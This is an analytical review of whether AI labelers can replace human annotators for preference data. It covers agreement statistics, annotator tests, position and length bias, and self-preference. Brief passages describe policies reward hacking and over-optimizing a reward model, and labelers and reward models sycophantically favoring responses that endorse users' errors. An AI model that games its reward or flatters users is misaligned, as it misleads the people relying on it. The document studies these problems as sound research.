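Lee and colleagues cite Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's 2023 study in their introduction as evidence that language models agree closely with human judgment, and other papers on AI labels cite it for the same reason. The study found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. However, it tested text classification, not choices between two responses.

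Gilardi and colleagues used tweets and news articles that trained annotators had already labeled. Annotators had to decide, for example, whether a text was relevant to content moderation, what position it took, and which of several topics it covered. The researchers had defined the categories, and they counted an answer as accurate if it matched the label that two trained annotators had agreed on.

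This procedure excludes the texts that divided careful readers, which are the closest equivalent to hard preference pairs. A tweet about a platform's moderation rules counts as "relevant" under the written definition, whatever the annotator thinks of it, but no such definition determines whether a 53-word answer about necklaces is better than a 356-word one. A model can therefore follow classification rules better than a crowd worker without sharing people's preferences between responses.

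The study also reported that ChatGPT had higher "intercoder agreement" than either crowd workers or trained annotators. This measured agreement between two different annotators for people, but between two runs of the same model for ChatGPT. The result shows that ChatGPT gave stable answers, but both runs would share any systematic error.

### Later tests on preference pairs

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared human and model labels on 300 preference pairs in Chinese. They had developed a method for generating preference data from a list of university subjects and wanted to know whether they could trust the models' labels. Three computer science PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, labeled the pairs independently. Six language models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek V2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, then labeled the same pairs.

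The students agreed with each other on 77 to 80% of pairs, and models agreed with individual students on 74 to 90%.

| | Average agreement with the other two students | Average agreement with the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Student 2 | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| Student 3 | 78.3% | 83.2% |

Using only the first student's labels, the models would appear to equal human agreement, but using only the second student's, they would appear to lead by eight points. The choice of model mattered less. Averaged over the three students, five of the six models scored between 83 and 84%, and Qwen2 72B scored 79%. Many agreement studies rely on a few annotators, so their results may depend heavily on who those people were.

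The AI labelers did at least as well as people here, but many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. Jin and colleagues generated responses with 65 models, the largest of which had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and for each prompt selected five responses that differed as much as possible. The prompts also covered hundreds of subjects outside computer science, so the students may often have judged answers they could not check.

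The models agreed with each other on about 90 to 96% of pairs, much more often than the students did. Newer model judges also tend to agree with each other when they rank whole systems. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 chatbots for undesirable social behavior, such as flattery. With GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge instead, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the original. Such agreement makes results easier to reproduce, but models with similar training could share preferences that people don't have.

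In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreed with themselves far more than they agreed with people. Each model scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97% of responses, and Qwen did so on 92%. But their average scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Both models scored responses higher than people did, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by nearly 10.

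The nine people in Tiwari's study had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for independent ratings of open-ended text and makes the human baseline hard to compare with others. The responses also came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model that developers now train on preferences. The study gives good reason not to assume that repeatable scores are accurate, but it is weak evidence of how well current AI labelers perform.

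### Have newer models closed the gap?

Two later studies tested several generations of models on the same items and also measured agreement among people. Neither used preference pairs, so they are only indirect evidence on whether newer models would avoid the shortfall that Dettmers and colleagues found.

In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models scored how well 1,994 answers to factual questions matched correct reference answers. Three human experts did the same task, giving 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a partially correct one and 1 for a fully correct one. The experts first completed a pilot of 350 tasks and needed 80% accuracy to continue.

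The researchers first removed models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36. They then calculated kappa between each model and each expert, because a model that always scored 0.3 points too low could have a high correlation while rarely giving the same score as a person. They compared each model's average kappa with the experts' average kappa among themselves, and counted a model as human-like if its average was within one standard deviation of the experts' average.

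Of the 54 models, 23 met this standard and four exceeded it. The boundary is imprecise because the standard deviation is based on only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. The highest model kappa was 0.813, barely above the experts' 0.801.

| Rater | Year of release | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, with each other | | 0.801 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.699 |
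| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5-chat | 2025 | 0.720 |

Newer models did not always agree more closely with the experts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 reached the human range, but GPT-5-chat agreed with the experts no more often than the original GPT-4. Larger models were not always better either. Llama 3 70B did much better than the 8B version, but Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.790, was slightly below Llama 3.1 70B.

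The task also changed how individual models compared. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models that Tiwari tested, agreed with people much better when they had a reference answer. Llama was clearly ahead of Qwen with a reference answer, whereas Qwen did better in Tiwari's study. A developer choosing an AI labeler therefore can't assume that the best model for checking facts is also best at choosing between two chat responses.

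The AI labeler fell short of the paper's stated human baseline in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model visited websites as if it were a customer and then suggested improvements. Three PhD students with experience in engineering teams decided whether each of 43 suggestions was useful, and GPT-5.4 then rated the same suggestions.

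At first, GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues added one sentence asking it to be more conservative, which raised its kappa with the majority of the students from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, which came out after their first experiments, reached 0.591. Both models were still below the average kappa between two students, which was 0.724.

That baseline seems to include the effects of discussion. The students' Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 when they worked independently and rose to 0.72 after they debated the cases and changed nine labels. The models took no part in the debate and annotators normally work independently, so 0.38 is a fairer baseline, and both models scored above it. With only 43 suggestions, each model's kappa has a standard error of about 0.13, so the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

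## Does matching human agreement show that AI labels are as good?

Matching the human agreement rate does not show that an AI labeler is as good as a person unless each pair has one right answer, the labeler and the people make their mistakes independently, and both agreement rates are measured on the same pairs against the same kind of reference label. Published comparisons rarely meet all of these conditions.

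The argument runs as follows:

1. Two human annotators choose the same response on a share H of pairs.
2. The AI labeler and a human annotator choose the same response on a share A of pairs.
3. A is at least as large as H.
4. Therefore the AI labeler's labels are as good as a human's.

Researchers can measure the first three, but they must infer the fourth, and that requires a definition of "good". The simplest definition is accuracy, or how often a labeler chooses the better response.

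### When the argument works

Suppose every pair has one right answer. Each human finds it with probability p and the AI labeler with probability q, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

H = p² + (1 − p)²

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Subtracting one from the other gives

A − H = (q − p)(2p − 1)

If people do better than chance, 2p − 1 is positive, so A exceeds H only if q exceeds p. The argument is valid under these assumptions.

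| Human accuracy (p) | AI accuracy (q) | Two humans agree (H) | AI agrees with one human (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 68% | 74% |
| 80% | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 52% | 58% |

Even a perfect labeler would agree with human annotators only as often as they are right. Differences in agreement are also smaller than the underlying differences in accuracy. If people are right on 70% of pairs and the AI labeler on 65%, two people agree on 58% of pairs and the AI agrees with a person on 56%. A study that measured each rate on a separate sample would need about 9,600 pairs per sample for an 80% chance of detecting that two-point gap at the 5% significance level. A small study that finds no significant difference between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that the AI and the people are equally accurate.

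The experts' accuracy p can also be calculated from the rate H at which they agree with each other, using p = (1 + √(2H − 1)) / 2. On MT-Bench without ties, experts agreed with each other 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time. If all the assumptions held, the experts would have been right on about 89% of those comparisons and GPT-4 on about 94%.

Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the formula applies to each pair separately and A − H is the average. Pairs on which people are close to guessing contribute almost nothing to the difference, however accurate the AI labeler is. On pairs that most people get wrong, a more accurate AI labeler lowers A − H. For example, if only 30% of annotators notice a plausible falsehood in one response, two annotators agree 58% of the time, but an AI labeler that notices it 90% of the time agrees with an annotator only 34% of the time.

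### One colleague or a majority?

H measures agreement between two individuals, but many studies compare the AI labeler with a majority label, which is easier to match. In the earlier example, people who are each right on 80% of pairs match one colleague on 68% of pairs and the majority label of three colleagues on 74%. An AI labeler that is right on only 73% of pairs matches that majority label on 68%. It would seem as accurate as the people, who also match each other on 68% of pairs, even though it makes about a third more mistakes than they do.

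The effect grows with the number of annotators. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could judge persuasive writing. In the study, 288 Prolific participants chose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics, with no ties allowed. Two participants agreed on 56.0% of pairs, while GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 72.0%, which the paper describes as substantially above the human baseline.

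Each participant judged 10 of the 50 pairs, so about 58 people judged each pair. In the formula, 56% agreement between two people corresponds to an accuracy of 67%. A majority of 58 such people would be right more than 99% of the time, and another person would match it on about 67% of pairs. Comparing a person with this majority instead of with one other person would by itself raise their score by 11 points.

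The study's appendix reports that, on average, 65.2% of participants agreed with the majority. Compared with this fairer baseline, GPT-5-mini's lead falls from 16 points to about 7. The model matched the majority on 36 of 50 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so this comparison can't show that it was better than a typical participant.

Dubois and colleagues avoided the problem in AlpacaFarm by comparing both the simulated annotators and a held-out worker with the majority vote of three other workers.

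### The 78% and the 73 to 77%

The two rates must also come from the same pairs. Lee and colleagues compare 78% for the AI labeler with 73 to 77% for people on summaries, but these rates don't come from the same pairs.

Lee and colleagues calculated the 78% AI agreement figure using only pairs that the original annotator had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point confidence scale. They took this filter from OpenAI's evaluation procedure, but Stiennon and colleagues did not apply it when they calculated human agreement. Both ends of the 73 to 77% human range therefore include pairs on which annotators had only a mild preference, while the AI figure excludes them. Both ends also come from summaries by a single SFT baseline.

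Comparing an AI labeler's agreement on clear pairs with people's agreement on all pairs can hide a large difference in quality. Suppose half of all pairs are clear, and each person chooses the better summary 95% of the time, while the other half are close, and each person chooses it 70% of the time. Two people then agree on about 90% of the clear pairs, 58% of the close ones and 74% overall. An AI labeler tested only on the clear pairs would agree with a person 78% of the time if it were right on 81% of them. Its 78% would look slightly better than the 74% for people, but it would be wrong on 19% of the clear pairs, nearly four times the 5% error rate of a person.

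The real distortion is probably smaller, because one annotator's confidence doesn't guarantee that others would find the pair clear. But difficulty still has a large effect on human agreement. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. The AI labeler's 78% is well within that range.

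The AI labeler was at a disadvantage because it was compared with a single annotator's label, and two of OpenAI's annotators agreed only 72% of the time, just below the range that Lee and colleagues used. Those annotators' pairs came from a wider dataset that included difficult comparisons between samples from a trained policy. A fair baseline would need a second person to label the same high-confidence pairs as the AI labeler.

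### When people simply prefer different things

On many pairs, people disagree because their tastes differ, not because someone made a mistake, as assumed so far. These pairs have no correct label, so accuracy can't be compared. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. An AI labeler that always picks the short answer agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. An AI labeler that matches the human split by picking the short answer at random on 60% of such pairs agrees only 52% of the time.

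| How people split | Two people agree | AI that always sides with the majority agrees with one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% | 8 points |

The formula gives the same numbers for a perfect labeler working alongside people who make mistakes. So agreement rates alone can't show whether an AI labeler is always right or always takes the more popular side in a matter of taste. In the study by Han and colleagues, four models agreed with experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers called these models "super-consistent" and suggested that they could be either more reliable than people or prone to oversimplifying complex judgments.

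Whether labels should match the majority's preference depends on what they are for. A developer who can release only one model may want the most popular choice. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers first have to decide what to estimate, which could be an average preference, a particular group's preference, each individual's preference, or some robust combination.

Majority labels also don't record how divided people were. If only 60% of people prefer the short answer in a kind of pair but every label favors it, training pushes the policy toward short answers more strongly than people's preferences justify. The graded labels that Lee and colleagues used could prevent this, but only if the AI labeler's probabilities reflect how divided people are.

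### Mistakes that people and the AI labeler share

The formula also assumes independent errors. Let c be the extra probability, beyond what independence predicts, that two labelers are both wrong about a pair. The probability that both are right rises by the same amount, so agreement rises by 2c. With c(AI) for the AI labeler and a person, and c(human) for two people, the difference becomes

A − H = (q − p)(2p − 1) + 2 × (c(AI) − c(human))

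An AI labeler can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still be less accurate. Suppose people are right on 80% of pairs and an AI labeler is right on 75%. If all their errors are independent, two people agree on 68% of pairs, while the AI labeler and a person agree on 65%, including the 5% where both are wrong. If the AI labeler and a person are instead both wrong on 8%, perhaps because both favor longer answers, they agree on 71%. A correlation of only about 0.17 between their errors is enough to raise agreement that much.

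People can also share mistakes, which makes an independent labeler look worse. Suppose two people are each right on 80% of pairs. If they are both wrong on 9% of pairs, rather than the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent, they agree on 78%. An AI labeler that is right on 90% of pairs and doesn't share their mistakes agrees with either person on only 74%. Adding annotators doesn't solve this, because a majority vote preserves any mistake that most of them make.

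### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test that compares the AI labeler and a person with the same colleagues on the same items. It needs at least three annotators, and the researchers suggest having them label 50 to 100 items. For categories such as "A is better", it works like this:

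1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find what share of the remaining annotators agree with the AI labeler and what share agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the AI labeler's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the AI labeler's. Equal shares count for both.
3. Test whether the AI labeler's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε. If so, the AI labeler wins against that person.
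4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI labeler passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. When there are two options and many annotators, the difference between the two rates in step 2 equals the difference in how often the person and the AI labeler side with the majority. If experts side with the majority on 85% of items, an AI labeler that does so on 66% would pass, given a large enough sample. Passing therefore means that the AI labels are good enough for their price, but they may still be worse than the human labels.

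Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators chose between chatbot conversations. GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts there in the main test, even with the 0.2 margin. A simple comparison of agreement rates would have favored it, because it matched the majority label on 68% of items while two experts agreed on 66%.

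This failure doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. The sample had only 120 items with about two expert verdicts each, so when one expert was left out, usually only one other remained as the reference. Calderon and colleagues warn that an AI labeler is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the noisy reference makes it hard to tell who matches it better. Annotators usually disagree a lot about preferences, so the test may reject adequate labelers on this task.

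The test also doesn't settle how to judge labels on matters of taste. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their scoring for categorical labels, the best possible labeler always predicts the majority vote. For subjective tasks, they suggest a modified version of the test that gives weight to minority opinions.

Models are ranked by their advantage probability, which is the AI labeler's rate from step 2 averaged over all annotators. GPT-5-mini's was 0.841 in Bamberger and colleagues' study, meaning that it did at least as well as the participant left out in 84.1% of comparisons. Ties count in its favor, which raises the score. Two participants disagreed on 44% of pairs, and each would have had the less popular answer in about half of those cases, so another participant would score about 0.78. A coin toss would score about 0.67. The published figures also imply that GPT-5-mini agreed with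 a single participant on roughly 61% of pairs, compared with 56% for two participants. It probably predicted others' choices somewhat better than a typical participant did, but by much less than the gap between 72% and 56% suggests.

Bamberger and colleagues could not use the pass-or-fail part of the test because nobody had judged more than 10 pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to data with few judgments per person. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score similar to kappa. The AI labeler passes if the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%, at a 5% significance level.

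With a standard reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, rising to 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On the preference pairs in MultiPref, labels from three people had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro made the labels more consistent, raising alpha to 0.33, but GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24 and the small model Gemma 3 4B lowered it to 0.14.

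Omar and colleagues could check their test against known answers on one dataset of labeled images, where people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate labelers when a right answer exists.

The test is less informative for matters of opinion. When the researchers simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views, an AI labeler that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. The researchers offer a stricter version that also fails an AI labeler for making the labels too consistent.

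They also found that a labeler answering at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and the persuasion study's alpha was 0.118. They acknowledge that biases shared by people and models limit every test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, however, worse labelers still passed less than 5% of the time.

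### Separating clear pairs from open ones

*Beyond correlation* (2024) divides items by how uncertain the human labels are, because a single overall score can hide where the AI's labels go wrong. For example, if half the pairs are clear and half are matters of taste, the overall score might not show that the AI labeler always picks the majority's choice on the second half.

| | Clear pairs | Matters of taste | All pairs |
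|---|---|---|---|
| A person chooses the favored response | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| The AI labeler chooses it | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Two people agree | 90.5% | 52% | 71% |
| The AI labeler agrees with one person | 84% | 60% | 72% |

The AI labeler is wrong more than twice as often as people on the clear pairs. It seems to do slightly better overall only because of the pairs that have no right answer.

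Sorting pairs this way requires several labels for each pair, and many preference datasets have only one. Even with three labels, some matters of taste will look clear, because three annotators will all agree on 28% of pairs where opinion is split 60 to 40. A fair human baseline on the unanimous pairs also requires a fourth annotator, since the first three agree on all of them by definition.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses items that may have several correct ratings. If ten annotators split six to four between two answers, six might have found only the first acceptable and four only the second, or all ten might have found both acceptable and had to pick one. An AI labeler that chooses the less popular answer goes against six people's judgment in the first case but makes no mistake in the second. Researchers could tell these cases apart by letting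 annotators mark every answer they find acceptable.

How researchers collect and combine human ratings can change which model judge looks best. In one study, the judge chosen by commonly used methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. The study was about choosing judges to evaluate AI systems, so it doesn't show how much worse a model would perform if it were trained on the wrong judge's labels.

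Allowing several answers also makes the test easier to pass. If annotators accept both responses on half of the pairs and only one on the rest, a coin toss gives an acceptable answer 75% of the time. AI labels still need to be compared with a human baseline scored by the same rule. Preference training also requires labels that show which response is better, and a reward model can learn from two equally acceptable responses only that their scores should be close.

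## Do AI labelers and humans make the same kinds of mistakes?

AI labelers and humans make only some of the same kinds of mistakes. Both tend to favor longer responses. Human labels contain much more random variation, while an AI labeler tends to repeat the same errors. AI labelers also favor responses in a particular position in the prompt, and they favor text written by themselves or by related models.

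The difference between random and systematic errors matters because collecting more labels reduces only the random ones. Suppose a labeler picks the worse response at random a quarter of the time. The majority of nine such independent labels is right on 95% of pairs. If the labeler instead always errs on the quarter of pairs in which the worse response is longer, all nine labels repeat the error and the majority is right on only 75%.

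### How consistent are the labels?

Dubois and colleagues define variance as the rate at which a source's labels differ from its own majority. It was 0.35 for crowd workers, 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for their pool of simulated annotators, and 0.43 for that pool with a quarter of its labels flipped at random. If every pair were equally hard and all labels were independent, a crowd worker would pick the generally favored response about 73% of the time, and GPT-4 would pick its own usual choice about 92% of the time.

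The comparison favors GPT-4. The workers' labels came from different people, so their variance includes differences in taste, while GPT-4's labels came from repeated runs of one prompt. The researchers also ran that prompt at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next word. Repeated labels should then be almost identical unless the prompt changes, which it did here because the researchers shuffled the order of the two responses. If order caused all the variation, GPT-4 must have changed its choice with the order on about a fifth of pairs. Much of its small variance may therefore be position bias.

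To estimate systematic error, the researchers compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels. One of their best GPT-4 prompts differed from the human majority on 33% of pairs, and the pool differed on 38%. Human bias is zero on this measure because the human majority is the standard. But that standard is itself unreliable. On the same assumptions as before, the majorities of two separate groups of four workers would differ on about 29% of pairs. GPT-4's 33% is only slightly higher, so noise in the human labels could account for most of it.

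### Over-optimization: better labels or a shared blind spot?

Random errors also affect how far developers can train a policy before it gets worse. Once reward hacking begins, the policy's reward model score keeps rising while its win rate falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Dubois and colleagues trained separate reward models on labels from crowd workers, from the deliberately noisy pool and from the single GPT-4 prompt. They then optimized against each reward model increasingly hard, for example by training longer or picking the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 responses. Win rates rose and then fell when humans did both the labeling and the judging. The same happened when the noisy pool supplied the labels and the pool without the added noise judged the responses. Win rates did not fall when GPT-4 was both labeler and judge.

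GPT-4's labels may have been better for training. Flipping a quarter of labels at random halves the favored response's lead, so a 90–10 preference becomes 70–30, though the same response stays ahead. On close pairs, a developer would need roughly four times as many labels to measure the smaller lead equally well. With only 10,000 pairs, a reward model trained on the flipped labels makes more mistakes for the policy to exploit.

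A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers varied the share of flipped labels and picked the best of an increasing number of responses. Over-optimization appeared when they flipped 25% of labels but not when they flipped 17.5% or none, even though the pool's 13 annotators often disagreed before any labels were flipped. Random errors can therefore cause the decline even when the underlying preferences stay the same.

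However, GPT-4 could not have detected a decline caused by its own biases, which would require a different judge to detect. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, the reward model learns to overrate them too, the policy writes longer answers, and GPT-4 rates them as better.

The researchers made one such comparison, asking people to compare several policies' responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

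| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |

People clearly preferred the policy trained on GPT-4's labels to the one trained on the noisy pool's labels, so the benefit did not come only from using GPT-4 as the judge. But the policy trained on the crowd workers' labels did better still, even though those labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's. Random error can't explain that result, which suggests that GPT-4's labels differed systematically from what people wanted.

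The evidence for this is limited. The five-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The policy trained on human labels also had an advantage, because crowd workers both labeled its training data and judged its responses. The comparison tested the policy trained on GPT-4's labels at only one stage of training. To find out whether GPT-4 had missed over-optimization, people would have to judge that policy's responses as optimization continued.

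### Position bias

When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the smaller PaLM 2 models chose the same position both times more often than the largest model did, and they favored the opposite position.

| Labeler | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favored on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, largest | 18% | First, in 94% of cases |
| PaLM 2, middle | 21% | Second, in 91% of cases |
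| PaLM 2, smallest | 56% | Second, in 99% of cases |

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight openly available models on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, with 1,000 pairs of responses for each task. On average, the models agreed with the human label on 63.0% of pairs when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. The researchers suggest that the second response has an advantage because it is closer to the final instruction.

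Some effects are much larger than the average. On summaries, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people on only 27.5% of pairs when the preferred summary came first, but on 93.8% when it came second. On at least 66% of pairs, it must have chosen whichever summary came second in both orders. If it never chose whichever came first in both orders, it gave a consistent answer on about 34% of pairs and agreed with people on 82% of those, so its judgment was reasonably good when position did not decide the answer.

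Other models favored the first option instead. Qwen2 7B agreed with people on 71.5% of summary pairs when the summary people preferred came first and 62.4% when it came second. A single model could also favor different positions on different tasks, so developers can't correct for position bias by assuming that labelers always favor the same one.

Shuffling the responses partly solves the problem of position bias. The reward model scores each response separately, without information about their order, so after shuffling, the bias acts as random error in its training data. Without shuffling, the bias can become systematic. For example, if a newer model's response always came second, a labeler that favored the second response would make the newer model look better than it was.

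Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, goes further by making the label independent of the order the labeler sees. But if the labeler gives only a verdict instead of probabilities, opposite verdicts cancel out and don't show which response is better. Averaging verdicts from Llama 3.1 70B would have left only about a third of the summary pairs with a usable label.

Asking the model to score each response separately avoids order effects. He et al. found that preferences inferred from scores of 1 to 10 usually agreed with human labels more often than direct comparisons did. For Qwen2 72B, agreement on summaries was 75.0% with scores and 71.4% with comparisons. The size of this advantage depends on how researchers treat equal scores, as it did for GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

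None of these methods removes a preference for something in the response itself. A longer response is still longer after the order changes.

### Length, confidence and flattery

People and AI labelers have a similar preference for longer responses. In Dubois and colleagues' data, crowd workers chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated pool of AI labelers chose it 64% of the time. Workers chose responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the pool. Replacing the workers with this pool would not have removed the preference for length. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these percentages don't measure how often labelers chose a worse answer because it was longer.

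In Lee and colleagues' study, policies trained on either kind of label also learned to write longer summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after reinforcement learning with human labels and 164 with AI labels.

The way researchers ask for AI judgments may make a larger difference. He et al. used Qwen2 72B to compare helpful responses directly or score them separately. Three policies trained on its comparisons wrote responses averaging about 650 to 670 characters, while four trained on its scores wrote responses averaging 185 to 502. Direct comparison may reward length more because the labeler sees the longer response beside a shorter one. However, the two groups of policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

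Human annotators have other biases that can lead them to favor persuasive responses over correct ones. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reported that crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A policy could therefore win more comparisons by writing more assertively, without becoming more accurate.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistaken belief to one that corrected it. Reward models trained on human preferences made the same mistake. An AI labeler that knows the right answer might avoid this mistake, but its own training on human preferences may also have taught it to favor agreeable responses.

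Agreement rates can't reveal biases that people and AI labelers share. Researchers can look for these biases by writing pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as length or confidence, or by using questions with known answers.

### A preference for familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model favoring its own outputs over text from people or other models. Under this definition, a model can show self-preference without recognizing its own writing. For example, it might prefer certain phrases or a certain structure that its own responses tend to have.

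Dubois and colleagues noticed that their simulated annotators favored responses from the models they were based on. The pool included annotators based on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Davinci003. It gave ChatGPT a 61.4% win rate against Davinci003, compared with 52.9% from human judges. GPT-4's win rate against Davinci003 was 79.0% from the pool and 69.8% from human judges.

Self-preference may not be the only cause of these gaps. Random errors pull win rates toward 50%, so a less noisy judge should give strong models higher win rates and weak models lower ones. That could explain the result for GPT-4, and it also fits the pool rating Davinci001, an older model, eight points lower than people did. Lower noise explains less of the result for ChatGPT, because people rated it almost equal to Davinci003 and reducing noise would barely change a win rate so close to 50%. The rest may come from self-preference,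 from people and the pool valuing different qualities, or from both.

A strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference, in which the model favors its own answer even though it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they were wrong, they favored their own answers more strongly than weaker models did. Writing a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced harmful self-preference.

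Researchers can tell whether a model's preference for its own answers is legitimate only when the answers can be compared objectively. They can't do this when a model prefers its own style in a poem or a piece of advice, because there is no answer key.

In datasets that combine responses from many models, an AI labeler may favor its own model's responses. This self-preference has a less direct effect when a different model, the policy being trained, writes both responses in a training pair. The labeler can still favor the response closer to its own style, which over many pairs could teach the policy to imitate that style.

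In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues found that model judges favored systems trained on data from a model related to the judge. The two models could be the same, one could be trained from the other, or both could belong to the same family. The study concerned generated training data, but preference labels could pass on a labeler's tastes in much the same way.

This makes it risky to compare human and AI labels by training a policy on each and using a model related to the AI labeler to judge which policy is better. He and colleagues trained policies on Qwen2 72B's labels but used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in their main comparison, which avoids the most direct form of the problem. They used Qwen2 72B as the judge when they tested different training settings.

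### How people and models apply principles

Annotators can also differ in which principles they put first. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two sets of human preference labels about safety. They asked GPT-4o to judge each pair of responses against 21 principles, one at a time, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. A pair had a consensus if at least one principle favored one response and none favored the other. The researchers then measured how often human annotators and models chose against the consensus.

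They also looked at pairs of responses on which principles conflicted. For example, an annotator who usually chose the more helpful response over the one that better protected privacy ranked helpfulness above privacy. The researchers used many such choices to estimate a full ranking, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from people. Identical rankings would give 0%, completely reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated rankings about 50%.

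| Annotator | Choices against consensus, Anthropic data | Choices against consensus, PKU data | Principles in opposite order from people, Anthropic data | Principles in opposite order from people, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
| Reward model trained on human labels (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
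| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

People appeared to apply the principles much less reliably than the large models did, but GPT-4o's result is almost meaningless because GPT-4o also decided what each principle favored. Claude and DeepSeek may have benefited too if they interpret principles similarly to GPT-4o.

The models could also decline to choose, and Buyl and colleagues excluded those pairs from the models' scores. Anthropic's crowd workers had to choose on every pair. They also hadn't seen these 21 principles, since Anthropic asked them to use their own idea of harm. Some of their choices against the consensus were probably careless, but others may have reflected something the principles left out.

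The rankings are more useful for identifying systematic differences. On Anthropic's data, people's top priorities were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The three large models generally ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. Because the models had similar priorities, combining their labels would leave much of this difference in place.

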